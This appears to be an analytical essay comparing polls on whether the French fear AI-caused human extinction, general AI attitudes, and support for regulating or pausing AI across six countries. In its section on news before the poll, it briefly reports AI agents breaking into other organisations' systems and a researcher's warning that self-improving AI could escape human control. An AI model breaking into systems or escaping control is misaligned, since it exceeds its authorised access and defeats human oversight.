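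Answers at the top of the scale give more support to the idea of French scepticism. Fewer French people than Americans called the destruction of humanity nearly certain, and the 4.8-point gap is more than twice its margin of error. However, more French people called the risk significant, which nearly offsets that gap. Perhaps a larger share of Americans are convinced that AI will kill everyone, or perhaps the French are less inclined to pick the most extreme answer on any subject. We could tell which if Public First had asked about other dangers on the same scale. Either way, the difference is between two degrees of alarm and doesn't measure how many people are unworried.

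Translation could also have affected the comparison. Levy gives the French levels as *modéré*, *important* and *quasi certain*. If respondents saw those words, *modéré* may have been slightly easier to choose than "moderate", because in French it can suggest a contained risk. This would inflate the French total. But the total for the two higher levels doesn't depend on how people understood *modéré*, and the gap in that total is only 1.3 points. Translation could have hidden a large French shortfall only if *important* were also milder than "significant", and if anything it is stronger.

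Excluding "don't know" answers could move the result by a few points in either direction. Suppose 10% of the French and 5% of Americans had no opinion. Among the rest, 69% of the French and 66% of Americans would see at least a moderate risk. If the "don't know" shares were reversed, the figures would be 66% and 70%. The first case, which raises the French figure relative to the American one, is probably closer to the truth because the French seem to know less about AI. In a survey of 21 countries for Google in September and October 2025, Ipsos (2026) found that 27% of people in France knew nothing about AI tools, compared with 18% in the United States.

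### Germany, Spain and Britain

According to Levy, clearly fewer Germans and Spaniards ("nettement moins nombreux") than French people saw at least a moderate risk. He gives no percentage for either country. With about 2,000 people surveyed in each country, the margin of error for the gap between France and Germany is about 3 points, so a German figure below about 59% would be lower than the French one by more than the margin of error. Levy presumably means a larger gap than that.

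A German poll from two months later offers a rough check that Levy's wording is plausible. *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026), from the digital industry's trade association Bitkom, reports that just under half of Germans in November feared that AI could wipe out humanity. "Clearly fewer" can therefore still be a great many people. If the German share in September was also about half, the French were some 12 points more worried, four times the margin of error. But this comparison fails the checklist on several counts, because Bitkom asked a different question at a different time. Fearing that something could happen is not the same as rating the risk of it moderate, and we can't tell which is easier to agree with.

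The German result matters because it shows that the French answered the extinction question like Americans, not like their neighbours. This rules out the broader claim that continental Europeans in general are calmer about extinction than the English-speaking world. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* did find a consistent difference of that kind in general attitudes to AI across nine countries, with France among the less negative. Among the publics in the extinction poll, a reputation for doubting the danger would best fit the Germans or the Spanish.

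Loupia writes that, of the six countries, only Germany and Spain had a clearly smaller share of people than France who saw at least a moderate risk. The British and Canadian figures were therefore close to the French one or above it. We can't conclude that France and Britain are tied, because the British figure could have been about 65% or more, which would put the French significantly below the British.

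Other polling suggests that the British figure would be close to the American one. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that 46% of Britons and 50% of Americans said AI already harms society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. The British were also hearing alarming news at the time, and YouGov found their worry about AI in general rising that same week. If the British share was about 63%, the French share is equal or very close to those of all three English-speaking countries. But 63% is a guess based on other questions, and a gap of five or six points between France and Britain would not be very surprising.

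### Five days after a resignation

Public First began its interviews on 13 September 2026. Several events shortly before that, and one during the fieldwork, could have pushed up the answers:

- In late July, more than 1,200 employees of large American AI laboratories called for international coordination and a slowdown in the most advanced systems, Levy wrote.
- On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI systems which act on their own, and later ones able to improve themselves, could escape human control. Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026), in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, wrote that the resignation revived the debate over AI risk and might prove a turning point.
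- By 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to moderate its pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him.
- On 14 September, the second day of interviews, the press reported that President Trump had rejected the idea. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, in a remark quoted by Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*.

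Hendrix adds that these calls followed months of incidents in which AI agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems, so people had more to base their views on than one researcher's letter. Still, the poll started five days after the resignation and a day after reports that the head of the same company wanted to slow down, so some respondents were bound to be at their most worried.

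This matters a great deal for the claim that "62% of the French fear extinction", because nobody asked them the same question in August. It matters less for the comparison between countries, because if the news raised worry by eight points in both France and the United States, the gap between them would not change. The comparison is distorted only if one public reacted more strongly than the other.

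Even a small difference in how the two countries reacted to the news could have hidden a real gap between them. The smallest French shortfall that the poll could reliably detect is about 3 points, and it found one of 0.7. A real 3-point shortfall would have shrunk to that size if the news had raised French worry 2.3 points more than American worry. It seems at least as likely that American worry rose more, since the researcher, the company and the president were all American, and American opinion on this subject does react to politics. YouGov found that the rise in worry about extinction since 2023 was almost entirely among liberals. In Public First's poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters. If Americans did react more strongly, the French would be the more worried of the two in a normal month.

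Other surveys suggest that many French people have not thought much about AI. In the nine-country survey that Social Europe described, carried out before the September warnings, between 41% and 45% of people in France, Germany, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave neutral or "don't know" answers about AI's merits. Together with the 27% who told Ipsos that they knew nothing about AI tools, these answers suggest that French opinion could still change a good deal. The worry may still be sincere, since a person who expects both real benefits and a real danger can be neutral on whether AI is good or bad overall. But opinions based on little information usually change more when the news changes, and worry could fall as well as rise.

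Levy reports that Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, sees the six-country results as a classic technology panic, in which people fear a technology before they have much experience with it and should grow less afraid as more of them use it. If he is right, countries where people use AI more should be less afraid of it. YouGov's *Public adoption, sentiment, feelings and regulatory demands on AI* allows a rough check. It finds that 46% of men and 36% of women in Spain use AI at least weekly in their personal lives, compared with 41% and 33% in the United States and 32% and 21% in France. Spain fits Chilson's theory, with the most use of the three and less fear, but Americans use AI considerably more than the French and are just as worried. Within France, the youngest adults, who nearly all use AI, are also the most in favor of a pause. Three countries are too few to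 settle the matter, but unfamiliarity alone is a poor explanation of the French figure.

Asking the same question again in a calmer month could help test whether the news caused the September tie between the French and Americans, but it would detect only fairly large changes. Measuring a change in the gap between two countries involves four samples, and with about 2,000 people in each, the margin of error is roughly ±4.2 points. If a second poll found the French 5 points below Americans, we would have some reason to think the news caused the tie, but a 3-point gap would be too small to tell.

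### When AI has to compete with nuclear war

In August 2025, more than a year before the warnings, YouGov asked its ranking question in nine Western countries, including France, letting people choose up to three causes of human extinction from a list. Depending on the country, 9% to 16% chose robots or AI, while 53% to 65% chose nuclear war. Because people could choose only three causes, some who didn't choose AI may still have been worried about it.

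On the ranking question, the French may be slightly less likely than Americans to choose AI. The American figure in that month's survey was 16%, the top of the range, so the French figure is at most 7 points lower and may be the same. With about 1,000 people surveyed in each country, a French figure of 13% or less would differ from the American one by at least the margin of error. But every other country in the range, including Germany and Britain, is also level with the United States or below it. A French figure of 11%, for example, would put France in the middle of a group of countries where few people choose AI.

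Even a clear gap between countries might only reflect a difference in other fears, because respondents had just three choices. In the US, 55% chose nuclear war, close to the bottom of the range. In some other countries the share was up to ten points higher, so more people there had only two choices left for AI and other threats.

The difference between the two polls is much larger than any difference between countries. If French opinion did not change between August 2025 and September 2026, at least 46% of French adults think the risk from AI is moderate or worse but would not put AI among the three most likely causes of extinction (62.3% minus 16%, where 16% is the highest share that could have put AI in the top three). Some opinions surely changed in that year, but YouGov's American series on concern about extinction rose only two points between June 2025 and April 2026, so a 46-point change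 is very unlikely.

As in the United States, people can take the danger from AI seriously and still think other things are more likely to kill everyone. A woman in Lyon might put the chance of human extinction this century at 10% from nuclear war, 8% from climate change, 6% from a pandemic and 5% from AI. She might call 5% a moderate risk, or even a significant one, but she would leave AI out if asked for the three most likely causes. If everyone in France gave the same answers, Public First would accurately report that 100% see at least a moderate risk, and YouGov would accurately report that 0% choose AI.

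A ranking question probably captures mainly people with the most extreme views. Anyone who thinks AI is nearly certain to destroy humanity should rank it among the top three causes. In the United States, 17% told Public First that this was nearly certain, and 16% chose AI from YouGov's list. In France, 12.2% thought it nearly certain, and between 9% and 16% chose AI. The figures come from different people a year apart, so the match could be a coincidence. If it isn't, the ranking question measures how many people are convinced of an AI catastrophe and gives very little information about how many consider one possible.

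### Why so few people put the danger first

Salience, or how much the danger matters to people in ordinary life, is a separate question. The answers depend on whether the pollster asks about AI in general or about extinction.

AI in general has become a fairly prominent worry. In June 2026, Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between great powers. The poll was taken three months before Coxon resigned, so the September news can't have affected the result. The figure is an average across rich and emerging economies, and the French share could be well above or below it.

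That third should not be counted as people who fear extinction. Dahlkamp's (2026) POLITICO article on the June poll, *People around the world see a winner on AI*, described Americans as increasingly worried about the resources AI consumes, the jobs it could automate and the misinformation it could spread, all of which people could plausibly experience within five years. Extinction is unlikely to appear on a five-year list if most people place it further off, as Americans did when Rethink Priorities gave them deadlines.

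In the American survey that Jain described, voters who thought extinction from AI likely seem to have been hardly more inclined than others to treat AI as a priority. 27% of voters thought extinction likely, 6% named AI as one of their top two issues, and about 2% did both. If the two answers were unrelated, we would expect 27% of the 6%, or 1.6% of voters, to do both, though rounding makes the 2% imprecise. About two-thirds of the voters who named AI did not think extinction likely, and presumably cared about jobs, children or electricity bills.

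This is strange if we take the answers literally, since someone who really expected AI to kill their family would surely list it above the price of food. Part of the explanation may be that people often say "likely" or "nearly certain" to express unease, rather than to make a forecast they would act on. The danger may also seem remote from people's own lives. According to Ipsos' *Vivre avec l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), 60% of people across 11 countries in late 2024 feared AI's impact on the world they live in, but only 50% feared its impact on themselves and their family. And voters who believe in the danger but see no politician offering to address it have little reason to name it as an issue, since naming an issue is partly a way of saying what they want from a government.

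None of these explanations is specific to France. The gap between seeing the danger and giving it priority is best documented among Americans, whose worry about AI nobody questions. A French commentator whose friends and colleagues never mention extinction may therefore still be wrong about how people would answer a pollster. An American commentator would probably also find that people don't bring it up.

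## Checking the result against general attitudes to AI

In the spring of 2025, 35% of people in France were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 50% of Americans that June. Taken alone, this survey suggests that the French worry a good deal less, but it didn't cover catastrophe. Most surveys that commentators cite about France have the same limit. They cover feelings about AI in general, or about its products and its effects on society.

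General attitudes to AI are still a useful check on the extinction result, which rests on one poll taken during a week of alarming news. If the French were calmer than Americans about every aspect of AI, the September tie would look more like an effect of that week's news. If the French are gloomy about everything, their answers on extinction may have little to do with AI.

### What goes into a country's mood

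Ipsos' regular AI Monitor survey covered 32 countries in 2026. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that products and services using AI made 62% of Britons nervous and 29% excited, compared with averages of 50% and 51% across all the countries. Ipsos asks about nervousness and excitement separately, so a person can report both, and a high figure for nervousness doesn't prove that a country has turned against AI.

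The other British results suggest what people are nervous about. Only 37% trusted companies that use AI to protect their personal data, and 38% trusted AI not to discriminate, both well below the international averages of 47% and 55%. More than half (56%) expected AI to make the job market worse, though Britons were less likely than average to think that AI would replace them in their own job (22% against 35%). None of these fears is about extinction, and someone who loves using a chatbot but expects its successors to kill everyone may not be nervous about AI products.

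People also judge AI very differently across areas of life. YouGov's nine-country survey of August 2025 asked about AI's impact on 17 of them. The net score for healthcare (the percentage of positive answers minus the percentage of negative ones) was at least +21 in every country. For job security, it ranged from −56 in Britain to +10 in Spain. The most common view in every country was that AI will destroy more jobs than it creates, but only 16% to 27% of workers worried about their current job. Ipsos found a similar gap between fear for the world and fear for oneself in its 11-country study of late 2024.

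To answer a question about AI in general, respondents have to combine their views on many topics, such as hospitals and jobs, and French respondents may weight these differently from Americans. Their answers measure whether a public likes AI, not whether it believes in AI catastrophe, so low general concern in France would not be evidence that the French dismiss the danger.

### France beside Germany, Britain and the United States

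The 35% comes from *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a 25-country comparison by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American pollster. Pew interviewed its French, German and British respondents by telephone, and drew the Americans from a panel that it recruits by selecting home addresses at random. The margin-of-error formula assumes random selection. The American sample, at least, comes closer to that than a volunteer panel would, although only about 3% of the people Pew originally selected got through every stage and answered.

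The other figures come from volunteer panels. English, Posthofen and colleagues compiled surveys from August, September and December 2025 in a research paper for YouGov. The samples were of ordinary size. In Germany, for example, YouGov's *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2025) cover 1,001 adults surveyed between 23 September and 1 October.

| Question | Source and date | Sample | France | Germany | Britain | US |
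|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life | Poushter and colleagues, January to April 2025 (US: June) | About 1,180 per country on average (US: 5,023) | 35% | 29% | 39% | 50% |
| Equally concerned and excited | Same survey | Same | 49% | 53% | 46% | 38% |
| Do AI's benefits outweigh its risks? (net score) | English and colleagues, August 2025 | Adults in nine countries | +4 | +11 | −3 | −11 |
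| AI's impact on society (net score) | English and colleagues, September and December 2025 | Almost 25,000 adults in 12 countries, all surveys together | −13 | −5 | −23 | −23 |
| AI's impact on the economy (net score) | Same surveys | Same | −14 | +5 | −10 | −6 |

On the Pew question, the French were clearly less concerned than Americans and somewhat more concerned than Germans. The 4-point gap with Britain is about the size of its margin of error, so the French and British may have been equally concerned.

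But the 15-point gap between France and the United States depends on how we treat people who said they were equally concerned and excited, who made up almost half of the French and 38% of Americans. If we add them to those who are mainly concerned, the totals are 84% in France, 82% in Germany, 85% in Britain and 88% in the United States, and the French-American gap shrinks to 4 points. Some of the people we added may feel little of either emotion, so these totals may overstate how many people are worried. Still, the two publics differ mostly in how many people are as excited as they are concerned.

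An earlier YouGov survey fits this explanation. In December 2024, YouGov asked people in 17 markets how they felt about AI's growing role in everyday life over the next decade. France had the highest share who were "concerned", at 27%, followed by the United States at 26% and Britain at 25%, while the average was 17%. Another 30% of the French were "cautious", also above average. The gaps between those three countries are within the margin of error, which would be about 2.7 points even with 2,003 people in each country, the largest sample YouGov used. But France was level with the United States a few months before Pew found it 15 points lower. The French seem about as concerned as Americans when they choose a word for their feelings, but more of them say they are equally concerned and excited when asked to weigh the two.

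Ignorance does not convincingly explain the milder French answers. In Pew's survey, 52% of the French had heard or read a lot about AI, second only to Japan (53%) and ahead of the United States (47%) and Britain (41%). Ipsos found that 27% of people in France knew nothing about AI tools, but both results can be right if many French people follow the news about AI without knowing the products.

Net scores need a wider margin of error than ordinary percentages, because a person who changes sides moves the score by two. If a fraction *p* of the sample gives the positive answer and *q* the negative one, then

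margin = 1.96 × √( ( *p* + *q* − (*p* − *q*)² ) / *n* )

In August 2025, 31% of the French thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks and 27% thought the reverse, a net score of +4 points. With 1,000 people, the standard error of that score is √((0.58 − 0.0016) ÷ 1,000), or 0.024, which makes the margin of error ±4.7 points for France alone and about ±6.7 for a gap between two countries. France's net score was 7 points above Britain's and 7 points below Germany's, so France was probably between them, though both gaps were only just larger than chance could produce.

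France's worst result was on the economy question, where its score of −14 was the lowest of the 11 countries for which English and colleagues give one. Britain scored only 4 points higher, so the two may have tied for last place, but the 19-point gap between France and Germany is real.

French opinion of AI had been improving until then. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review, tracks the share of people in Ipsos's surveys who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products. Between 2022 and 2025, that share rose by 10 points in France, 12 in Germany and 5 in Britain. The French rise may not have continued, given that the share in Britain fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026, and excitement there fell by 8 points in the last year.

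### Is France halfway between English speakers and continental Europe?

One way to read these figures is that English-speaking publics dislike AI, continental Europeans are more relaxed, and France falls between the two. YouGov's August 2025 survey closely supports this reading. In the four English-speaking countries, 25% to 28% of people expected more benefits than drawbacks, and 31% to 36% expected the opposite. In all five continental countries, more people were positive and fewer were negative than in any of the English-speaking countries. France had the least favourable figures of the five.

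In the English-speaking countries, 33% to 36% of people also worried about AI's impact on their future careers, compared with 21% to 28% on the continent. Ipsos, drawing on its own surveys, similarly places Britain among the "more anxious anglophone countries", which include the United States, Canada and Ireland. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that 35% of Americans thought AI's impact on society was negative and only 10% thought it positive, while a majority called it mixed.

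Politics may explain part of the contrast. A nine-country survey by the think tank Mandate, described in Social Europe, found that left-wing hostility to AI is mainly American and British and hardly exists in continental Europe. If so, the English-speaking average includes a left-wing group hostile to AI that has no large French counterpart.

Pew's results fit much less well. In Italy 50% were more concerned than excited about AI, the same as in the United States, and in Greece 47% were. Britain and Spain tied at 39%. France was in the middle of the nine European Union countries surveyed, with four more concerned and four less. On that evidence, France looks typical of continental Europe, which has some of the most worried publics in the world.

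Italy is the most awkward case, because YouGov found Italians fairly positive only months later, with 36% seeing more benefits than risks and 22% more risks than benefits. YouGov and Pew asked different questions, but their methods may also matter. YouGov surveys people online, while Pew telephoned its Italian respondents. Pew found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely to be mainly excited about AI. It also found that 58% of Italians aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 34% of those under 35. An online panel probably misses some of the older people who rarely use the internet and are wary of AI. If so, people in the continental countries YouGov surveyed may be less relaxed about AI than they appear, and online polling explains part of the contrast with English speakers.

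The English-speaking countries don't form a consistent group either. In YouGov's surveys from the autumn and winter of 2025, Canada scored −2 on AI's impact on society and +7 on the economy, both milder than the French scores and fairly close to the Dutch ones. France was more negative about the economy than any English-speaking country. So France falls between the two groups on one well-designed question, but not on several others.

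Wealth and use of AI are two other proposed explanations for the differences. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup study which found that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". This may help explain why rich countries differ from poor ones, but it explains little of the variation among the countries in YouGov's surveys. The Dutch and the Spanish use AI most in their personal lives, with over 40% doing so at least weekly, and both publics lean positive. Roughly a quarter of the British and the French use it weekly, and the British are among the most negative.

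English and colleagues suggest that English-speaking opinion could be an early warning for the rest of Europe, since social and commercial changes have often reached English-speaking countries first. If so, the milder French attitude would be temporary. The Ipsos trend only weakly supports this, because opinion became more favourable in France, Germany and Britain up to 2025. The idea will be more plausible if French opinion has followed the British downturn since then.

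### Are the French just gloomy about everything?

France has a reputation for national pessimism, and polling supports it. Ipsos' *What Worries the World?* (2026) surveyed 24,032 adults in 30 countries between 20 March and 3 April 2026. In France, 91% said the country was on the wrong track and 93% called the economic situation bad, both the highest of any country surveyed.

This is a more serious problem for the extinction result than the language groups are. If French people give the bleaker answer whatever the poll question, their 62.3% on extinction would partly reflect that habit. The French could then take the danger less seriously than the less gloomy Americans do, even though the two countries tied on this question.

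To test this, we need a measure of pessimism unrelated to AI from the same year as the AI surveys, and we can use Ipsos's question about the economy. Ipsos published its 2026 figures with each country's change over twelve months, so we can work out the results for April 2025, when Pew was finishing its European interviews. In France, for example, the share calling the economy good fell by 10 points to 7%, so a year earlier 17% had called it good and 83% bad.

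| | France | Germany | Britain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic situation is bad, April 2025 | 83% | 72% | 74% | 63% |
| Country is on the wrong track, April 2026 | 91% | 82% | 78% | 65% |
| More concerned than excited about AI, 2025 | 35% | 29% | 39% | 50% |

(The first two rows come from Ipsos, the third from Poushter and colleagues.)

The French were 20 points more pessimistic than Americans about the economy but 15 points less concerned about AI. If pessimism drove the answers about AI, the French should at least have been more concerned than Americans. Germans were also more pessimistic than Americans on both general questions, yet they were the least concerned about AI of the four countries.

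Adding more countries still doesn't support the idea that national gloom explains concern about AI. Across the twelve Western countries in both the Ipsos and the Pew surveys, the correlation between calling the economy bad and being mainly concerned about AI is −0.16, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. Twelve countries are few, but if national gloom were the explanation, the correlation should be clearly positive.

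Pessimism does seem to affect answers to questions that mention the economy. Across the ten countries with both an Ipsos figure for April 2025 and a YouGov score for AI's expected impact on the economy, gloomier publics tended to have worse scores, with a correlation of −0.59. Chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about one time in thirteen. With the Ipsos figures for April 2026, the correlation is −0.68, which chance would produce less often. So the French score of −14, the most striking result in YouGov's survey, may largely reflect what the French think of their economy.

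Something similar may happen with questions about government. YouGov's net score for AI's impact on the running of national and local government was −20 in France, the same as in Britain and slightly above the −27 in America. Confidence in French politics was already very low. Euronews (2025) cited an Ipsos finding that 81% thought French democracy no longer worked properly, a view shared by most voters except among supporters of President Macron's party. But the French do not always choose the bleakest answer. On news and the media, where there is also plenty to be pessimistic about, 47% of them thought AI's impact was negative, compared with 51% in Germany and 57% in Britain.

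The extinction question doesn't mention any French institution, and the countries' ranking on it doesn't match their ranking on pessimism. On the wrong-track question, France was the most pessimistic of the six countries in that poll, Germany was second and Canada was last. But the Germans were clearly less worried about extinction than the French, while the Canadians were about as worried as the French or more worried. Only Spain fits the pattern, with less pessimism than France and less worry about extinction.

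The wrong-track question is an imperfect measure of temperament, though. In the American sample, 68% of Republicans but only 15% of Democrats said the country was heading in the right direction, which surely has more to do with who was president than with temperament. To rule out the effect of general pessimism within France, a pollster would have to compare the extinction answers of French people who think their country is on the wrong track with those of people who don't. With 91% in the first group, a sample of 2,000 would leave only about 180 people in the second, and the margin of error for the gap would be more than 7 points.

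### Does nervousness about AI predict belief in catastrophe?

If people answer the extinction question based on their general feelings about AI, fear of extinction should be highest in the countries where people feel most negative about AI. The six countries in the September 2026 poll allow a rough test.

| Country | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity, September 2026 | Mainly concerned about AI, 2025 | Benefits minus risks, August 2025 | Impact on society, late 2025 |
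|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63% | 50% | −11 | −23 |
| France | 62.3% | 35% | +4 | −13 |
| Canada | Close to France or higher | 45% | −3 | −2 |
| Britain | Close to France or higher | 39% | −3 | −23 |
| Germany | Clearly lower than France | 29% | +11 | −5 |
| Spain | Clearly lower than France | 39% | +31 | +20 |

(The third column comes from Poushter and colleagues, the last two from English and colleagues.)

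Scores on the question about benefits and risks correctly predict which countries worry less about extinction. Germany and Spain, the two that Loupia singled out as less worried, have the two most positive scores. Pew's question gives the wrong prediction for Spain, because the Spanish were more concerned than the French. The question about society gives the wrong prediction for Canada, because Canada's score was milder than Germany's.

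The country order is weak evidence that mood is connected with belief in catastrophe, since only one measure in three succeeded. There are 15 ways to pick two countries out of six, so a measure with no connection to extinction would still single out Germany and Spain one time in 15. With three such measures, the chance that at least one succeeds is almost one in five. Mood probably does have some connection with belief in catastrophe, though, since the Germans are mild on nearly everything and the Americans are not.

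The French fear an AI catastrophe more than their general mood about AI would lead us to expect. On Pew's question, France is 6 points above Germany and the United States is 21 points above, so the French are less than a third of the way from the German mood to the American one. The benefits question gives almost the same result, 7 points out of 22. If belief in catastrophe followed mood, and half of Germans saw at least a moderate risk, as Bitkom's later poll suggests, we would expect about 54% in France. The actual figure was 62.3%. Even if the German figure were 57%, the predicted French figure would be about 59%, still 3 points too low.

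The timing of the surveys may explain some of the excess. The mood surveys in the table are from 2025, and French attitudes to AI could have worsened by September 2026, as YouGov found British attitudes had. The excess could also come from French respondents who told Pew they were equally concerned and excited. Pew's main figure doesn't count them as concerned, but some may enjoy using AI and still fear a later version.

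People can feel negative about AI without fearing extinction. English and colleagues point out that robots or AI averaged 13% on YouGov's ranking question, one point behind "the bees dying out". They conclude that these publics, though lukewarm about AI, seem unlikely to see it as an existential threat. A ranking question can't support that strong a conclusion, but the result fits a public whose complaints about AI are mostly about jobs, news and democracy.

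We can't tell from country averages whether the people who are nervous about AI products are also the ones who fear extinction. They might be the same people in one country, while in another pensioners worry about their data and young programmers worry about superintelligence. Both countries could still have identical totals on both questions. A pollster could find out by asking each respondent about general feelings and then about extinction in the same survey.

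## Comparing support for regulating, slowing or pausing AI

Most French people want rules for AI, and more of them would suspend development of the most advanced models than continue it. No other public in the September 2026 poll was clearly more supportive of a suspension. But the French are much less willing than the British or Canadians to accept their own country falling behind for the sake of safety.

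These results are consistent because people can support rules without wanting slower development or a pause. In the United States, support drops steeply from one demand to the next. In the autumn of 2026, 86% of Americans backed independent safety standards for AI companies, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll, and 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to a poll by the research centre AP-NORC, reported by Ortutay and Sanders. Yet at most 51% wanted a pause in the development of more powerful systems, judging by the six-country range that Молотов (2026) gives in *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian summary of the September poll. Roughly a third or more of Americans therefore want standards but not a pause.

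### Rules, even if they slow AI down

In September 2025, YouGov asked people in seven EU countries to choose between two statements. One was that "effective regulations" should come first, "even if this slows down the development of AI". The other was that AI should "be developed freely, even if this means that the industry is less regulated". Depending on the country, 55% to 73% chose regulation and 11% to 20% chose free development. The later twelve-country paper by English and colleagues adds Britain and the United States.

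| | Effective regulation | Free development | Regulation, among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 78% | 8% | 91% |
| Spain | 73% | 16% | 82% |
| United States | 71% | 14% | 84% |
| France | 59–73% | 11–19% | 76–87% |
| Germany | 59% | 19% | 76% |
| Romania | 55% | 20% | 73% |

(The French ranges follow from the other results. Romania and Germany had the lowest support for regulation and the highest for free development, and Spain's 73% was the highest in the EU group.)

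The French supported regulation less than the British did. Even the top of France's range is 5 points below the British figure, and the margin of error for that gap is about 3.3 points if YouGov questioned 1,000 people in France and 2,000 in Britain. Excluding "don't know" answers doesn't close the gap. The British figure looks stable, since 4,668 British adults split 79% to 8% when YouGov (2026) asked them a question with the same opening words in February. French support could be anywhere from 12 points below American support to 2 points above it, and it was at least as high as German support.

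A low figure for regulation can reflect indecision rather than a wish for looser rules. In YouGov's German results, men were more likely than women to choose regulation (62% to 56%) but also more likely to choose free development (24% to 13%), because 30% of the women answered "don't know". Among people with an opinion, women were more likely to choose regulation (81% to 72%). Indecision could lower the French figure in the same way. In the nine-country survey that Social Europe described, 44% of the French were neutral or undecided about AI's merits.

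Existing law doesn't explain the differences within Europe. The EU's AI Act might reduce demand for regulation, but it covers both Germany and Spain, and support for regulation was 14 points higher in Spain. Dislike of AI doesn't explain the differences either, since the Spanish were the most favourable to AI of the twelve publics.

Sacchi and Buzzelli report that in a survey of 24,493 people in 11 countries, including France, a majority in every country wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Support was again highest in Britain, at more than 80%, and lowest in Italy and South Korea, at about 60%. The French figure is somewhere in that range. The interviews took place in 2024 and 2025, before the warnings of September 2026.

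The French are among the most likely to want more regulation of social media. English and colleagues found that 63% of French people thought the rules for social media companies were too relaxed, compared with 61% in Britain, 48% in the United States and 42% in Germany. This is hard to reconcile with a general French dislike of regulating technology.

French and European policy was moving in the opposite direction to French public opinion. At the Paris summit in February 2025, President Macron called for Europe to "resynchronise with the rest of the world", a stance that YouGov contrasts with its own results. The EU's AI Omnibus, which came into force in July 2026, simplifies how the AI Act works in practice and postpones several obligations for high-risk systems.

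### Whom people trust to regulate AI

People may hesitate to ask for rules if they don't trust the authorities who would write them. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025) gives the results of an early 2025 survey on how much people trusted various powers to regulate AI effectively.

| Trust / distrust in | France | Germany | Britain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own country | 47% / 45% | 70% / 20% | 57% / 30% | 44% / 47% |
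| The European Union | 47% / 46% | 71% / 21% | 56% / 28% | 43% / 40% |
| The United States | 21% / 71% | 33% / 56% | 37% / 48% | 44% / 47% |
| China | 17% / 74% | 23% / 65% | 24% / 62% | 13% / 76% |

The French trusted all four less than the Germans and the British did. This probably reflects their wider distrust of politics more than their views on AI policy. Americans trusted their own country about as little.

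Low trust could raise or lower support for regulation. Some people may want strict rules because they expect officials to be lax, while others may see no point in rules that officials will handle badly. Across countries, trust doesn't predict demand for rules in general. Of the four publics, Germans trusted their country most and were among the least supportive of regulation, while Americans trusted theirs least and their support was 12 points higher than Germans'.

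Trust seems to matter more when a question names the enforcer. English and colleagues asked whether the EU (or, in countries outside it, the respondent's own government) should enforce its rules on large technology companies even if doing so risked angering President Trump. In France 53% wanted enforcement and 17% a softer approach, compared with 64% and 11% in Germany and 75% and 9% in Britain.

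Doubt about the EU would be enough to explain most of the French shortfall, even if the French don't favour leniency towards technology companies. Support for enforcement was also 53% in Italy, where only 42% trusted the EU to regulate AI. In Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, 61% to 71% trusted it to do so, and 64% to 68% wanted enforcement. Five countries are too few to be sure, and some French respondents may have feared American retaliation.

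### Slowing down and falling behind

Americans' answers about the pace of AI also depend on how the question is worded. Hendrix compares five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

The September 2026 poll asked people in each country the same question, whether they would accept their country falling behind for the sake of more responsible and safer AI. Levy reports that 42.6% of the French would accept this and 40.2% would not. By the formula for net scores, the margin of error on that 2.4-point lead is 3.9 points, so the French were about evenly divided.

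In Britain and Canada, about 53% would accept falling behind, roughly 10 points more than in France. That gap is more than three times its margin of error, and it is the best evidence that the French want less restraint than some other publics. Translation probably didn't cause it, because *prendre du retard*, the phrase in Levy's account, can just mean running late, which should have made the French option easier to accept.

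Americans hesitated too. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes POLITICO's finding that Americans were "split" on whether to slow down and potentially fall behind. Many, particularly Trump voters, wanted to keep a lead over China and other countries. Those same Americans were as likely as the French to see at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity, so people can evidently take the danger seriously and still be reluctant to fall behind.

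British support for caution on AI depends heavily on which drawback the poll question mentions. When YouGov's question gave slower AI development as the drawback of regulation, respondents favoured regulation by 78% to 8%. *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024), published by the Washington think tank ITIF, reports that 43% wanted to move responsibly at the expense of speed, while 39% wanted to move fast to stay at the frontier. British opinion may have shifted in the year or so between the polls, but hardly enough to explain why caution led by 70 points in one and 4 in the other. The wording matters because many people would see slower AI as a benefit, whereas few want their country to lose its place at the frontier.

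The ITIF result is also almost identical to the French split of 2026. If the two questions are comparable, the British then held the views the French hold now, and have since become more cautious. It's at least as likely that the apparent change comes from the wording, because "responsible" and "safer" together may attract more people than "responsibly" does alone.

Competitiveness is much less popular when it is one goal among several. IE University's *European Tech Insights* (2025) covers 3,010 adults in ten European countries, including France, Germany and Britain. As Europe's top technological goal, 42% chose safety and resilience, 36% inclusion and 22% competitiveness. The sample has about 300 people per country, which is too few for a useful French figure.

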